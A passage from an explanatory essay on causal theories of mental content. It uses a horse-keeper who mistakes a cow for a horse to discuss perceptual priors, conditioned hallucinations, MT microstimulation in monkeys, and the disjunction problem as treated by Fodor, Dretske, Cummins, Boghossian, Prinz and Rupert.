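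The model also predicts errors of direction. A thin, slanted rhombus moving horizontally appears to do so at high contrast, but at low contrast it appears to move diagonally. Its sides all slant in nearly the same direction, so a slower, diagonal movement fits them almost as well as the true one. A fat rhombus has sides at more varied angles, so the prior has less influence, and it appears to move horizontally at either contrast. Weiss and colleagues showed three people a range of faint rhombuses from thin to fat, with 100 presentations each, and asked them to point a computer cursor in the direction of movement. The perceived direction shifted gradually from diagonal towards horizontal as the rhombuses got fatter, as the model predicted. The model also fits an earlier experiment by another group, in which people who watched faint slanted lines got the direction wrong far more often than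 if they had guessed, seeing the lines move up when they were moving down.

This single rule covers an impressive number of illusions, but Weiss and colleagues set its one adjustable number by hand for each experiment and had no direct evidence that the brain contains this prior. In *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, Stocker and Simoncelli (2006) inferred the shape of the prior and the amount of noise from the variability of people's judgements. Their model described every subject's data accurately, but this is not an independent measurement, since the prior comes from the same kind of judgement it is supposed to explain. A rival explanation, supported by some behavioural evidence, is that the brain has learned a link between speed and contrast in natural scenes. On either explanation, the faint stripes look slow because of the state the brain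 was in before they appeared.

### Hallucinations from training

If priors cause errors, giving someone a new prior should sometimes produce an error. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who repeatedly experience a sight and a sound together may come to hear the sound when only the sight is present. *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors* (Powers, Mathys and Corlett, 2017) used this effect to study people who hear voices.

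Participants listened for a tone in white noise while a checkerboard appeared on a screen. The experimenters first measured how loud the tone had to be for each person to detect it. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, they then played many tones at that level early on, so that people learned to associate the checkerboard with a tone, and later made the tones fainter or left them out. A report of a tone on a trial without one counted as a conditioned hallucination. The 59 participants formed four groups:

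| | Diagnosed psychotic illness | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Hear voices | 15 | 15 |
| Do not hear voices | 14 | 15 |

All four groups reported hearing some tones when none had been played. People who heard voices in daily life, with or without a diagnosis, reported more of these tones (P = 0.00006) and were more confident about them. The groups were about equally good at detecting tones at their own thresholds. They differed only when the tone was absent or so faint that people would detect it just a quarter of the time.

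Powers and colleagues fitted a model with a parameter, ν, for the weight of the prior relative to the sensory evidence. Suppose, to simplify, that the checkerboard makes a tone 80% likely and the noise in the headphones makes it only 10% likely. At ν = 1 the two have equal weight, so the average is 45% and the listener would probably say no. At ν = 3 it is 62.5%, and the listener would probably say yes. People who heard voices had higher values of ν (P = 0.0004). Participants with a psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to register that the checkerboard had stopped being a reliable sign of a tone, like the horse-keeper who has not caught up with the sale of the horses.

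Brain scans are evidence against the possibility that some people were just readier to press "yes", because areas that respond to real tones were more active during conditioned hallucinations than when people correctly reported silence. In the model, too, the differences were in perception and not in the decision to respond. But expecting or imagining a tone might activate the same areas, and the groups were small, with about 15 people each. The result is also relevant to a dispute in psychiatry, because some researchers had attributed hallucinated voices to priors that are too weak. *Predictive coding and hallucinations*, a published comment on the study, connects it with the principle that psychiatric symptoms are changes in how a normal system works. On this approach, the mechanism that causes the horse-keeper's error also produces voices when the prior has too much weight.

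### Changing a judgement with an electrode

Researchers in these experiments inferred the earlier brain state from behaviour. Newsome, Britten and colleagues instead changed it directly. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (1990) describes their work on the middle temporal area (MT) of the monkey's visual cortex, where more than 90% of neurons respond selectively to a direction of movement. Neurons that respond to similar directions lie close together, so a small current can affect a group that responds most strongly to, say, upward movement.

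Five rhesus monkeys learned to watch a cloud of dots for one or two seconds. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions while the rest jumped about at random, and the monkeys reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. The responses of one MT neuron indicated the direction slightly more reliably than the monkey's own reports. When 12.8% of the dots moved together, the neuron's responses to the two directions hardly overlapped, and at 0.8% they were indistinguishable. A decision based on this neuron and an imaginary twin with the opposite preferred direction would have been right 82% of the time with 4.4% of the dots moving together, while the monkey needed 6.1% to be right as often.

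To find out whether the monkeys' judgements depended on MT, the experimenters destroyed two or three square millimetres of it. A monkey then needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to make its judgements on the affected side of the visual field. Its performance on the other side did not change, and neither did its ability to judge the angle of stationary stripes. With practice, the monkey recovered within a week.

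In the stimulation experiments, the group passed a 10-microampere current through a cluster of neurons, at 200 pulses per second, for as long as the dots were visible. They did this on half of the trials and compared the results with the other half. The current shifted the monkeys' choices towards the direction of motion to which the stimulated neurons responded most strongly.

The moving dots carried the same signal with and without the current, so the changed judgements came from a change partway along the chain. The later links responded to the state that reached them, however it had arisen. An expectation that altered the same neurons as the current did, and in the same way, should have the same effect. The experiment can't show whether the monkeys saw the dots move differently or only chose a different light, because they reported their judgements only by moving their eyes. Critics of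 Fodor have used examples involving electrodes to argue against his theory of which causes fix content.

### Thoughts of horses without a horse in view

People often come to believe that a horse is nearby without sensing one. Hoofprints in the mud or a neighbour's remark can be enough. Ryder, adapting a phrase of Fodor's, writes that a ripple in "tuba-infested waters" could make someone think that there is a tuba, and so could a report in any language the person understands. Given suitable earlier brain states, almost any pattern of receptor activity can lead to a "horse" token.

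Beliefs of this kind can be false even when the believer's senses and reasoning work well. Suppose the neighbour glimpses the cow, mistakes it for a horse, and telephones to say that a horse has got into the field. The listener hears every word correctly and has good reason to trust the neighbour, but forms a false belief because of a mistake that happened in the neighbour's brain. According to Dretske's xerox principle, a chain passes on the information that there is a horse only if each link carries it, and the neighbour's belief did not.

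Other tokens have the wrong cause without being mistaken. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes people think of a dog, and so may the thought of a bone. Answering the question doesn't involve judging that a dog is present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this case to separate the problem of explaining false belief from the problem of explaining how meaning is fixed, which philosophers often treat as one. Even a theory that explained every false belief would still need to explain why "dog" means dog and not "dog or question about Fido". It would have to identify which of a representation's many causes fixes its meaning, called the content-determining cause. Requiring better viewing conditions wouldn't help, because hearing a question is normal.

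### Does "she expected a horse" assume what it should explain?

The horse-keeper took the cow for a horse partly because she expected a horse. This is a good everyday explanation, but it describes her earlier state by its content, and a causal theory is supposed to explain where content comes from. The theorist therefore has to explain what makes that state an expectation of horses. The theorist might answer that horses caused it, but cows she saw on other dark nights also helped cause it. The theorist might call those cases mistakes because of what she expected on those nights, but would then have to explain what gave those earlier expectations their content.

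One reply is to describe the earlier state physically. Bayes' rule becomes addition when odds are expressed as logarithms. The horse-keeper's prior odds of 9 to 1 become +2.2, the dim outline adds 0.4, and the features visible by day would subtract 4.5. A hypothetical cluster of cells fires whenever its total is above zero. In the horse-keeper's brain, past encounters have left its resting level at 2.2. Tonight's signal raises the total to 2.6, so the cluster fires, while in daylight the total would be −2.3 and it would stay silent. In the dairy farmer's brain the resting level is −2.2, and tonight's signal is too weak to make the cluster fire. This explains the different responses without mentioning horses or expectations.

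Rupert (1998), in *On the relationship between naturalistic semantics and individuation criteria for terms*, argues that a naturalistic theory of content must pick out representations in non-semantic terms from the start. Identifying one as "the representation with such and such content" would beg the question, because the theory is supposed to assign that content. Rupert considers the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how states change over time, as a source of non-semantic descriptions.

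The physical description explains why the cluster fired, but not why its firing was a mistake. Nor does it show that the resting level is a prior. A criterion depends on the odds multiplied by how bad one error is relative to the other, so a resting level of 2.2 would also suit a brain for which horses and cows were equally likely but a missed horse was nine times as bad as a false alarm. Calling the level an expectation of horses also assumes that the cluster stands for horses.

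A causal theorist can accept this. The theorist cited the expectation to explain how a cow came to trigger "horse", and a physical description of the expectation is enough for that. The explanation becomes circular only if the expectation's content also helps determine what "horse" means. That would happen if the theory held that "horse" means whatever causes it in people with no misleading expectations. Paul Boghossian has made a related objection to theories that appeal to ideal conditions.

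Another reply is to start from perceptual states that need no theory. A photon changes the shape of a rhodopsin molecule regardless of what the person believes. If causes alone fix the content of such early states, the regress can stop there, and the content of later states can build on theirs. The motion illusions make it doubtful that many perceptual states are free of theory, since a prior appears to affect something as basic as perceived speed. But a bias towards slow speeds may just be a fact about how cells connect, with no content of its own, and the physical description would then include it too.

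Williams (2017), in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, explains content by structural resemblance to the world instead of by causes. He draws on predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the mismatch. On this view, the content of an expectation would depend on how the brain's model as a whole matches the animal's surroundings, so there would be no need to sort the expectation's past causes one at a time. However, Williams also holds that these models serve practical success rather than accuracy, which makes it harder to say in what sense the belief about the cow is false.

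### Cummins and Rupert on whether detection needs a theory

Cummins (1997), in *The LOT of the Causal Theory of Mental Content*, argued that the causal theory fails because of the role earlier states play in perception. "LOT" stands for language of thought, a system of mental symbols that combine as words do in sentences. Cummins starts from the fact that the brain has no receptor for horses. A rod cell in the eye can respond directly to photons, but a brain can respond to horses only by interpreting the light, which requires a body of knowledge that he calls a theory. The argument runs as follows, with a horse in place of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's dog.

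1. On the causal theory, a basic symbol "horse" means horse only if something in the brain can detect horses.
2. Detecting horses takes a theory of them, which includes the facts that they have manes, hooves and four legs.
3. Holding this theory takes symbols for manes, hooves, legs and the number four.
4. A brain would therefore need mental symbols before it could acquire any.

It would help if "horse" were a combination of other symbols rather than a basic one. Cummins replies that the causal theory still needs some basic symbols. The theory requires a detector for each one, and a finite brain has room for only so many detectors. Since a person could have unlimited different thoughts, those thoughts must be combinations of a limited stock of basic symbols. The basic symbols might stand only for things that receptors detect directly, such as brightness, with "horse" built from those. But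 Weiskopf reports that attempts to find a fixed set of basic concepts from which all others can be built have had discouraging results, and he doubts that perceptual concepts are enough.

In 1975, Fodor had raised a similar difficulty about learning. If a child learns a concept by testing hypotheses, then to learn "horse" she must test a hypothesis such as "these animals are horses", which she can't do unless she already has the concept. Fodor concluded that experience triggers basic concepts rather than teaching them, and that the trigger may have nothing to do with what the concept is about. Weiskopf finds it hard to believe that people get the concept of a tiger from tigers, pictures of tigers and lessons about tigers merely by accident.

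*Coining Terms in the Language of Thought* (2001) is Rupert's long reply to Cummins. Much depends on whether a brain can acquire a new basic symbol without first stating in other symbols what it stands for. Weiskopf argues that it can. He counts a psychological process as learning if the environment drives it and it lastingly improves what a creature's mind can do. The result doesn't have to be a proposition. A child who sees many horses may store images of them and begin to notice features she used to ignore, without confirming any hypothesis. Eventually her brain responds to horses with a new state, and a causal theorist can say that this state means horse. The "theory" in step 2 would then be a trained mechanism, and step 3 would not follow, because a mechanism can be sensitive to manes without containing a symbol for them.

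This answer is convincing for horses but less so for x-rays and cells, since, as Weiskopf says, people acquire those concepts only after a good deal of theory and evidence. By then they have plenty of other concepts in which to state the theory, so these cases don't start a regress. Cummins's argument therefore threatens a causal theory on which all the knowledge used in perception consists of sentences in the language of thought, but not one that allows trained detectors at the lowest level. Such detectors still give the causal theorist a problem. If the horse-keeper's detector was trained in this field, about one in ten of the animals that shaped it were cows, and it fires at cows on dark nights as regularly as it fires at horses by day.

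## Why a mistaken cause is not part of what a belief means

If the horse-keeper's detector fires at cows on dark nights as well as at horses, a causal theorist needs a reason to say that it stands only for horses. Fodor explained in 1984 why such a reason is hard to find, a difficulty known as the disjunction problem.

1. A representation means whatever its tokens correlate with best, where the correlation holds because the one causes the other.
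2. Horses cause "horse" tokens.
3. Cows on dark nights cause them too. If they didn't, nobody would ever make this mistake.
4. "Horse" tokens therefore correlate better with the wider class, horses and cows on dark nights, than with horses.
5. So "horse" means horse or cow on a dark night.
6. When the cow in the field causes a token, a cow is there on a dark night.
7. So the token is true, and the onlooker has made no mistake.

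The horse-keeper's record illustrates step 4. Of her tokens on seeing the dim outline, 93% are true if they mean horse, and all are true if they mean horse or cow on a dark night. Fodor calls step 1 a kind of "principle of charity" because it always favours the reading on which the thinker is right. Another source of confusion, such as a large deer in fog, would only add another alternative to the meaning.

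Explaining how the cow triggered the token doesn't answer the argument. Someone who thinks "horse" means "horse or cow on a dark night" can accept that the light was dim and that the horse-keeper expected a horse. Those facts are sources of error only if horses were the right cause, which is what the theorist has to show.

A representation can also have two different kinds of cause that are both right. Boghossian mentions in *Naturalizing Content* that "jade" applies to two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A jeweller who applies the word to a piece of either is correct. The theorist therefore needs a physical difference between the way nephrite causes "jade" and the way a cow causes "horse".

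The problem also extends beyond false belief, since a question about Fido can prompt a thought of a dog without any error. Boghossian gives another case, in which thinking about horses leads someone to think about cows, again without error. A theory that excluded every mistaken cause would still have to exclude these causes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds causes that have little to do with thinking, such as LSD, a brain tumour or a random quantum event in a nerve cell.

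The earliest repairs to the causal theory restrict which causes determine what a belief means. Some include only causes that operate in certain conditions, and others include only causes that operated at a certain time.

### Normal conditions

Stampe appealed to normal conditions in his 1977 paper, using a tree stump as his example. In normal weather a tree adds one ring a year, so the number of rings represents its age. If a drought prevents growth for a year, a twelve-year-old tree will have only eleven rings. On Stampe's view, those rings represent an age of eleven years, because an eleven-year-old tree would have produced them in normal weather. The stump therefore misrepresents the tree's age.

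Normal conditions for seeing might include good light, a moderate distance, an unobstructed view and a brain free of drugs and electrodes. Under these conditions, horses cause "horse" and cows don't. The cow in the field could trigger the token only because it was dark, so the token means horse and is false. The same rule excludes LSD from the meaning. It also agrees with how people read instruments. If corroded terminals make a voltmeter read zero, people don't conclude that zero means "no voltage or corroded terminals".

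Fodor replies that the voltmeter example is persuasive only because people built voltmeters to measure voltage. He compares the voltmeter with a coin in his pocket, whose diameter depends on both the air temperature and his body temperature. If either temperature stays fixed, the diameter varies with the other, so one could call either temperature the thing represented and the other a normal condition. Nobody made the coin to indicate either one, so there is no basis for choosing between them.

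As with the coin, the tree's eleven rings are a false record of its age but a true record of how many seasons were good enough for growth. Stampe also allowed that insects boring into the tree might produce rings. Fodor asks why those rings should misrepresent the tree's age rather than correctly represent the insect damage. They may not even be tree rings, just as marks left by wind in sand may look like an English sentence without being one.

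Even if the theorist could settle all this and show that "horse" means horse when it is used in daylight, it would not follow that it means horse at night. The same brain cells might stand for horses when the light is good and for horses or cows when it is bad. Alternatively, the conditions might be part of the content, so that "horse" means horse-in-good-light. Every token on a dark night would then be false, even one that a horse had caused.

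The theorist also cannot use one list of conditions for every representation because, as Ryder points out, recognising tubas takes light and recognising stars takes darkness. The theorist must list light for one group of cells and darkness for another, without first asking which group stands for stars.

In 1984 Fodor thought the best hope was to define normal conditions biologically, as those in which the mechanisms that produce beliefs perform their natural function. He accepted the consequence that any belief formed in normal conditions would have to be true. The horse-keeper's case makes this consequence seem hard to accept, because her eyes and brain were working as well as anyone's when she mistook 40 cows for horses. Night comes every day, and the rods in the eye work best in dim light, which weakens the reply that darkness is an abnormal condition.

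### The learning period

In his 1981 book, Dretske placed the conditions that fix a mental state's meaning in each person's past. While a child is learning what a horse is, a teacher shows her horses close up and in good light, so that the signals are strong enough to carry the information that a horse is there. Her brain develops a state that responds selectively to that information, and this fixes the state's meaning. Later, weaker signals that lack the information can trigger the same state. The state keeps the meaning it acquired during the lessons, so it can now be false.

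This proposal improves on the appeal to normal conditions in two ways. The relevant conditions are those of an actual period in the child's life, so a theorist doesn't have to choose them. The proposal also explains why a token at night means the same as a token by day, since training has already fixed the meaning of the state they both belong to.

Fodor objects that no definite moment separates learning a symbol from using it in earnest. Dretske's proposal also covers only learned representations, so it doesn't explain how an innate one could be false. In *Covariance II*, Cummins adds that animals seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. If Dretske counted only perfect training as learning, there might be no learning at all.

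Fodor's main objection would apply even to perfect training. Suppose a child sees a hundred horses and correctly tokens "horse" each time. A week after the lessons end, a cow on a dark night triggers another token. If that cow had stood in the same darkness on the last day of the lessons, it would have triggered a token then too. The training therefore linked "horse" to anything that is either a horse or a cow on a dark night, even though no such cow appeared during the lessons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which a fox triggers "dog" just after a pupil trained on dogs graduates, and would have done so just before.

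Dretske could answer that only the animals that actually appeared during the learning count, but this fits poorly with his theory, in which information depends on what would happen as well as on what does. Fodor cites Dretske's own verdict on a planet that has both H2O and XYZ, the liquid from Putnam's Twin Earth. If someone there learns "water" from samples of XYZ alone, Dretske says, their belief that something is water is the belief that it is either H2O or XYZ. H2O counts because it would have produced the same response, even though it played no part in the learning, and by that reasoning the cow counts too.

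A better answer is that the cow could not have stood there in the dark during the lessons, because the teacher held them in good light, where it would not have triggered "horse". But then the lighting excludes the cow and the learning adds nothing, so the theorist must still explain why daylight is the right condition for "horse" and darkness for "star". Cummins concludes that Dretske's proposal is essentially an appeal to ideal conditions, combined with the implausible claim that those conditions actually hold while people learn.

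Fodor considers another reply Dretske could make, which is that the teacher would have corrected the child for calling a cow a horse during the lessons, but not for calling a horse a horse. This distinguishes the two animals, but it makes meaning depend on which responses the teacher intends to reward. Intentions already have content, so the naturalistic constraint rules out using them to explain it. A cow's moo could also correct the child, but only if her brain already treats mooing as evidence against "horse", and the theorist would have to explain that too. Dretske later turned to trial and error, in which the results of a response determine whether it is kept, as part of a theory of functions.

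### Beliefs that interfere with other beliefs

Both proposals require a situation in which only horses can cause "horse". Boghossian argues that nobody can describe such a situation in terms that satisfy the naturalistic constraint, and he gives two main reasons.

One of Boghossian's reasons is that people may be unable to detect some differences. He imagines a liquid, ABC, that is a different substance from water but can be told apart from it only in gravity as strong as that inside a black hole, where nobody could survive long enough to test it. In any situation a person could be in, ABC would have the same effect on the brain as H2O, so no choice of conditions can prevent it from causing "water". Yet if XYZ isn't water, ABC presumably isn't either. A causal theorist might accept a wrong answer about an imaginary liquid, but Boghossian's other reason is harder to set aside because it concerns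 ordinary thinking.

What a person comes to believe on seeing something depends on their other beliefs. Boghossian's example is someone who sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and thinks "Lo, a magpie". This person may believe that Australia has no currawongs, or that magpies make the currawong's call. Or the Pope may have said that the bird is a magpie, and the person may believe whatever the Pope says. Better light would not prevent any of these errors. Likewise, someone who believes that a film crew has dressed a horse up as a cow can clearly see a real cow's horns and udder at noon and still believe it is a horse.

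A situation free of error must therefore exclude the belief about the film crew, along with every other belief that could lead from a cow to "horse". The list of such beliefs is endless, and it identifies each one by its content. Replacing the list with "no misleading beliefs" would use the notion the theory is meant to explain. Describing the beliefs physically would require knowing which brain states are beliefs about film crews, which already requires a theory of content. Even excluding every source of error would not be enough, because a thought of cows can lead to a thought of horses without any error.

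Boghossian adds that if someone found a suitable physical description by luck, nobody could ever establish that it was suitable. This point seems weaker, because people accept many theories for giving the right answers in the cases anyone can check, and they might accept a theory of content for the same reason.

*Reconciling semantic dispositionalism with semantic holism* (Podlaskowski 2010) reports one of several replies in defence of ideal conditions. McManus argues that any claim with the proviso "other things being equal" has an endless list of exceptions. For example, a struck match lights unless it is damp, there is no oxygen, the head has crumbled, and so on. Nobody can complete the list, but struck matches still tend to light. This is a good answer to the complaint that the list of misleading beliefs is too long, but it doesn't remove the circularity. We can describe dampness physically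 without a theory of matches, but we need some account of a belief's content to identify it as a belief about film crews.

In his own reply, Podlaskowski suggests that a representation gets its content from a whole network of dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways. He therefore stops treating misleading beliefs as interference. Someone might be disposed to token "magpie" on seeing a magpie, and also to infer "magpie" from "magpie droppings". The ways one belief can lead to another then help give both beliefs their content, and the theorist can explain these links by how the dispositions are related.

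This explains how beliefs depend on one another, but not which uses of a representation are mistakes. A tired person may infer "horse" from "cow", and we still need to know what makes that inference a mistake instead of part of the network. Podlaskowski says that the dispositions that fix content are those that operate in appropriate conditions, but he takes no position on what those conditions are.

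A theorist might also try to avoid the list by pointing to an example. In his 1987 book, Fodor argued that a theory of content needs only a reliable connection between things and symbols, however the brain achieves it. Cummins shows how easily a theorist can then satisfy the letter of the naturalistic constraint. The theorist picks an occasion on which a horse did cause a "horse" token, calls the mechanism responsible M, and says that if M operated on any horse in circumstances like those, a "horse" token would result. This claim contains no words for meaning, aboutness or intention.

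Cummins thinks this identifies a case of representation without explaining it. He compares it to defining caloric, the supposed substance of heat, as whatever increases in a pan of tap water on a lit stove. The definition picks something out but doesn't explain what it is. The phrase "circumstances like those" also hides the original difficulty. The night with the cow resembled many occasions on which the horse-keeper really saw a horse, and the theorist has to say which resemblances matter.

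### The first cause of a concept

Jesse Prinz, in a 2002 book, relied on a concept's history instead of error-free conditions. On his view, as Ryder explains it, a concept can be about only the thing or kind of thing that caused the person to acquire it, which Prinz calls its incipient cause. If someone acquires a concept from seeing Monarch butterflies, Viceroy butterflies, which look very similar, may later trigger it too, even regularly and in perfect light. But Viceroys are not part of what the concept means, because they played no part in its origin.

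Fodor's objection to the learning period is that a Viceroy would have triggered the concept if one had flown past earlier. This doesn't apply to Prinz's account, which counts only what actually happened. Ryder notes that history can also explain thoughts about individuals. For example, a child who has lost a toy may want that toy and not an exact duplicate. Both would affect her senses in the same way, but only the lost toy is part of her past.

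However, many things were present when the concept began. If the horse-keeper acquired "horse" from seeing a mare in daylight, the causes also included the image on her retina and the good light. Prinz excludes the retinal image by also requiring a lawful connection between the concept and what it is about. Ryder thinks Prinz still cannot exclude the good light, which would leave "horse" meaning horse in good light.

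The first cause also belongs to many kinds. The mare was a horse, a mammal, and a member of the class of things that are either horses or cows on dark nights. The lawful connection rules out mammals, since most of them don't trigger "horse", but it doesn't rule out the last class. The theorist could insist that only natural kinds count, which would work for horses and butterflies but not for chairs, and people can mistake other things for chairs too.

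Sometimes a concept seems to be about something other than what first caused it. Cummins gives the example of Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a rare mouse for a potion. She has never seen a mouse and learns to catch them by practising on shrews. Cummins holds that the mental state she develops means mouse, because she is training to catch mice. A defender of Prinz could reply that she gets the concept partly from what people tell her, since she knows that mice work in the potion and shrews don't. This reply is reasonable, but if it is right, the first things to trigger a state do not always determine what it is about.

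Artiga (2012) finds no theoretical or empirical reason in Prinz's work for giving the first cause such a special role. He also argues that the requirement makes Prinz's theory vulnerable to the problem of Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman would talk and act just as the person does, but he would not have acquired his concepts from anything, so on Prinz's theory they would not be about anything.

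The theory would be less sensitive to accidents if it gave weight to all the early causes, not just the first. Boghossian takes from the philosopher Saul Kripke the idea that "gold" applies to the kind of substance that most of the original samples belonged to, even if a few were iron pyrites. By the same rule, the horse-keeper's concept would mean "horse", because about nine in ten of the animals that shaped it were horses. But all of those animals were either horses or cows. If the class with the most members among them determined the meaning, the concept would again mean "horse or cow", unless something else about horses made them the relevant class.

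## Choosing the right cause by laws or by statistics

A horse can trigger the mental token "horse", and so can a cow on a dark night. Cows may be able to trigger it only because horses can, and they trigger it much less reliably. Fodor built a theory of content on this dependence. Robert Rupert, Marius Usher and Chris Eliasmith instead compare how reliably different things trigger a token. These theories neither require a description of ideal conditions nor rely on what first caused the token.

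### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

A depends asymmetrically on B if A can't exist without B, but B can exist without A. In an example from Lancaster University's *Fodor*, nobody can page a child by name unless she has a name, but people can name her without ever paging her.

Fodor applied this relation to the causes of a representation in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined the theory in *A Theory of Content* (1990). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, "X" means X if three conditions hold:

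1. It is a law that Xs cause "X".
2. If some other kind of thing, Y, actually causes "X" by virtue of being Y, its power to do so depends on the law that Xs cause "X", and that law does not depend on Y's power in turn.
3. This dependence holds at one time. If the law about Xs failed now, the other causes would stop working now.

Suppose horses have a certain look that triggers "horse", and a cow on a dark night shares that look. If the look stopped triggering "horse", neither animal would trigger it. But if the onlooker learned to recognise cows by their gait, cows would no longer trigger "horse" and horses still would. The cow's connection to the token therefore depends on the horse's, but not the reverse. So "horse" means horse, and the onlooker's belief that the cow is a horse is false.

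"Horse or cow on a dark night" fails the same test. That wider class triggers the token only because horses do, and if cows no longer triggered it, the law about horses would still hold. The theory also covers causes that involve no mistake, since the question about Fido presumably triggers "dog" only because dogs do. It doesn't require a situation free of misleading beliefs, either. Someone who expects a horse in a cow costume may take a cow for a horse at noon, but on Fodor's view the cow would still trigger the token only because horses do.

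The third condition excludes dependence that lies only in the past. A dog that associates a bell with food salivates at the bell because food made it salivate first, but salivation doesn't mean food. In *Covariance II*, Cummins discusses Broomhilda, a mouse-catcher who practised on shrews only for the sake of catching mice. He argues that her mental state's connection to mice is no more fundamental than its connection to shrews, because without the shrews she would have no connection to mice at all. Fodor replies, as he does to other stories about unusual learning, that only her present dispositions matter. Cummins finds this rather ad hoc, although a theory of what a thought means now has some reason to focus on the present.

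### What would have to change

Cummins also tests the asymmetry claim directly. The animal causes the look and the look causes the token, so the connection between animal and token can be broken at either step.

| Change | Do horses trigger "horse"? | Do cows on dark nights? |
|---|---|---|
| The look no longer triggers "horse" | No | No |
| Cows no longer have the look | Yes | No |
| Horses no longer have the look | No | Yes |

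Fodor needs cows to stop triggering "horse" if horses do, which happens only if the look loses its effect. He also needs horses to keep triggering it if cows stop, which happens only if cows lose the look. He therefore has to imagine a different kind of change in each case. If horses lost the look, perhaps through a disfiguring disease, cows would still trigger "horse".

Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against using different changes. He objects that the result is at best a technically defensible equivalence, which doesn't explain why "horse" means horse. People usually judge what would have happened by imagining the smallest change that makes the supposition true, so using different changes is not a fault in itself. Fodor could say that rewiring one onlooker's brain is a smaller change than altering every horse. But then the meaning of "horse" would depend on how one measures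 the size of imaginary changes, which would be odd.

### Jade and diseases

The asymmetry disappears when nobody can tell two causes apart. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, both triggered "jade", and neither could have stopped triggering it unless the other had too. Because each link depends on the other, "jade" can't mean jadeite or nephrite under the second condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that it can't mean jade either, because the law that jade triggers "jade" would fail if either the law for jadeite or the law for nephrite did.

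As Cummins reports it, Fodor's 1987 version answers this by having the representation mean "one or the other" where two causes are on a par, which is the right result for jade. But some mistakes follow the same pattern. Doctors may be unable to tell two diseases apart in their patients, even though they understand the difference and can explain it. Anything that stopped one disease from triggering the diagnosis would then stop the other as well. The theory therefore implies that the doctors' concept covers both diseases and that they never misdiagnose one as the other, which seems wrong.

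Fodor could say that the doctors' concept is not basic, because it gets its content from the rest of what they know. Cummins replies that one could construct a similar case for a simple concept such as puce, a shade of purplish brown. If he is right, two concepts can have the same pattern of dependence but differ in content, so something else must account for the difference.

### Electrodes, and an explanation that may run backwards

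Some causes of a token don't seem to depend on its proper cause. The current that Newsome and colleagues passed through monkeys' brains shifted the animals' judgements however the dots on the screen moved. A well-placed electrode, or perhaps a drug, could presumably trigger "horse" in the same way, even if horses had no effect on the brain. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised this objection in 1994. If almost any brain event can be triggered this way, few or no representations will meet the second condition.

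The word "actually" in that condition gives Fodor a partial defence. Most people never have an electrode in their brain, so electrodes do not actually cause their "horse" tokens. But this makes meaning oddly easy to lose. If a surgeon triggered a patient's "horse" token with a current, the patient's representation would no longer meet the conditions, although she would surely go on thinking about horses.

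Critics also ask why the dependence should exist. A token is a pattern of electrical and chemical activity, and it is not obvious why a cow should be able to produce that pattern only because a horse can. Saying that the token means horse, and that the onlooker mistook the cow for one, explains the dependence by the meaning, but the theory is supposed to explain the meaning by the dependence. Adams and Aizawa made this objection, as did several others in the 1990s. Cummins makes a similar one, since he thinks that a "mouse" token caused by a shrew is an error because it means mouse, and that it might mean mouse even if the dependence ran both ways.

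Fodor has a reasonable reply for perception. The cow causes the thought by the same physical route as the horse, through its appearance, and we can describe that route without mentioning meaning. Such a reply is harder to give for tokens that arise in thought. Suppose an injury leaves a woman unable to recognise horses by any of her senses, but she still thinks of a horse when someone asks which animal runs in the Derby. The question still causes the thought, although perceiving a horse no longer does. Fodor could say that horses still affect her through what other people tell her about them. But the obvious connection between those conversations is that they are about horses, and the theory can't use that because it has to describe the connection without mentioning meaning.

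### Are sufficient conditions enough?

Fodor claimed only that his conditions are sufficient for meaning, not that every meaningful state must satisfy them. Stampe and Dretske stated their theories in the same way. On this reading, neither the patient with the electrode nor "jade" is a counterexample, because the theory doesn't apply to states that fail the conditions.

This move is legitimate because the theory is meant to answer the many people who doubt that physical facts could be enough for meaning, and a single set of sufficient physical conditions would do that. However, some real thoughts have to meet those conditions, or the theory will be true but irrelevant to human minds, and the electrode case casts doubt on whether any do. The patient's thoughts of horses also seem to have the same content as her neighbour's. It would be strange if the neighbour's had that content because of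 asymmetric dependence and hers had it for some unrelated reason.

The retreat doesn't help when the conditions hold but the meaning is absent or different. *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning* argues that some dependencies of Fodor's kind have nothing to do with meaning. In *Robustness without asymmetry*, Manfredi and Summerfield (1992) also deny that Fodor has found conditions that are both sufficient and naturalistic.

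### Rupert's best test

Fodor treats the connection between cows on dark nights and "horse" as a law. Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, asks why, if it is a law, such cows trigger the token so rarely. His own theory relies on how often each kind of thing triggers it:

success rate of K for "X" = (times that Ks have caused "X") / (times that Ks have caused any token at all)

"X" means the natural kind with the highest success rate. A natural kind is one that is useful in sciences such as physics, chemistry and biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three kinds.

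| Kind | Meetings | Meetings that triggered "X" | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| K2 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| K3 | 4 | 1 | 25% |

K1 caused four of the eight tokens, more than any other kind, but "X" means K2, because whenever K2 triggered a thought, it triggered "X". So a term can mean a kind that doesn't cause most of its tokens. Rupert suggests that horses may cause only 5% of his own "horse" tokens, and that other thoughts and what people say cause the rest. But when a horse makes him think of anything, he almost always thinks "horse", so the success rate of horses is probably above 99%.

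The theory deals quite well with causes that troubled Fodor's theory. Only actual events count, so an electrode that nobody has implanted makes no difference. LSD is a chemical kind, but it probably triggers many different tokens and none of them consistently. Rupert makes a similar point about the heart. Nobody would token anything without a beating heart, so hearts help cause every token, and their success rate for any one token is therefore tiny. The theory also explains why "tiger" doesn't mean mammal, since most mammals trigger other tokens.

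Rupert's account also gives a sensible result for jade. It lets a term mean two kinds if their success rates are roughly equal and well above those of all the others. Jadeite and nephrite would meet this condition, so "jade" would mean both.

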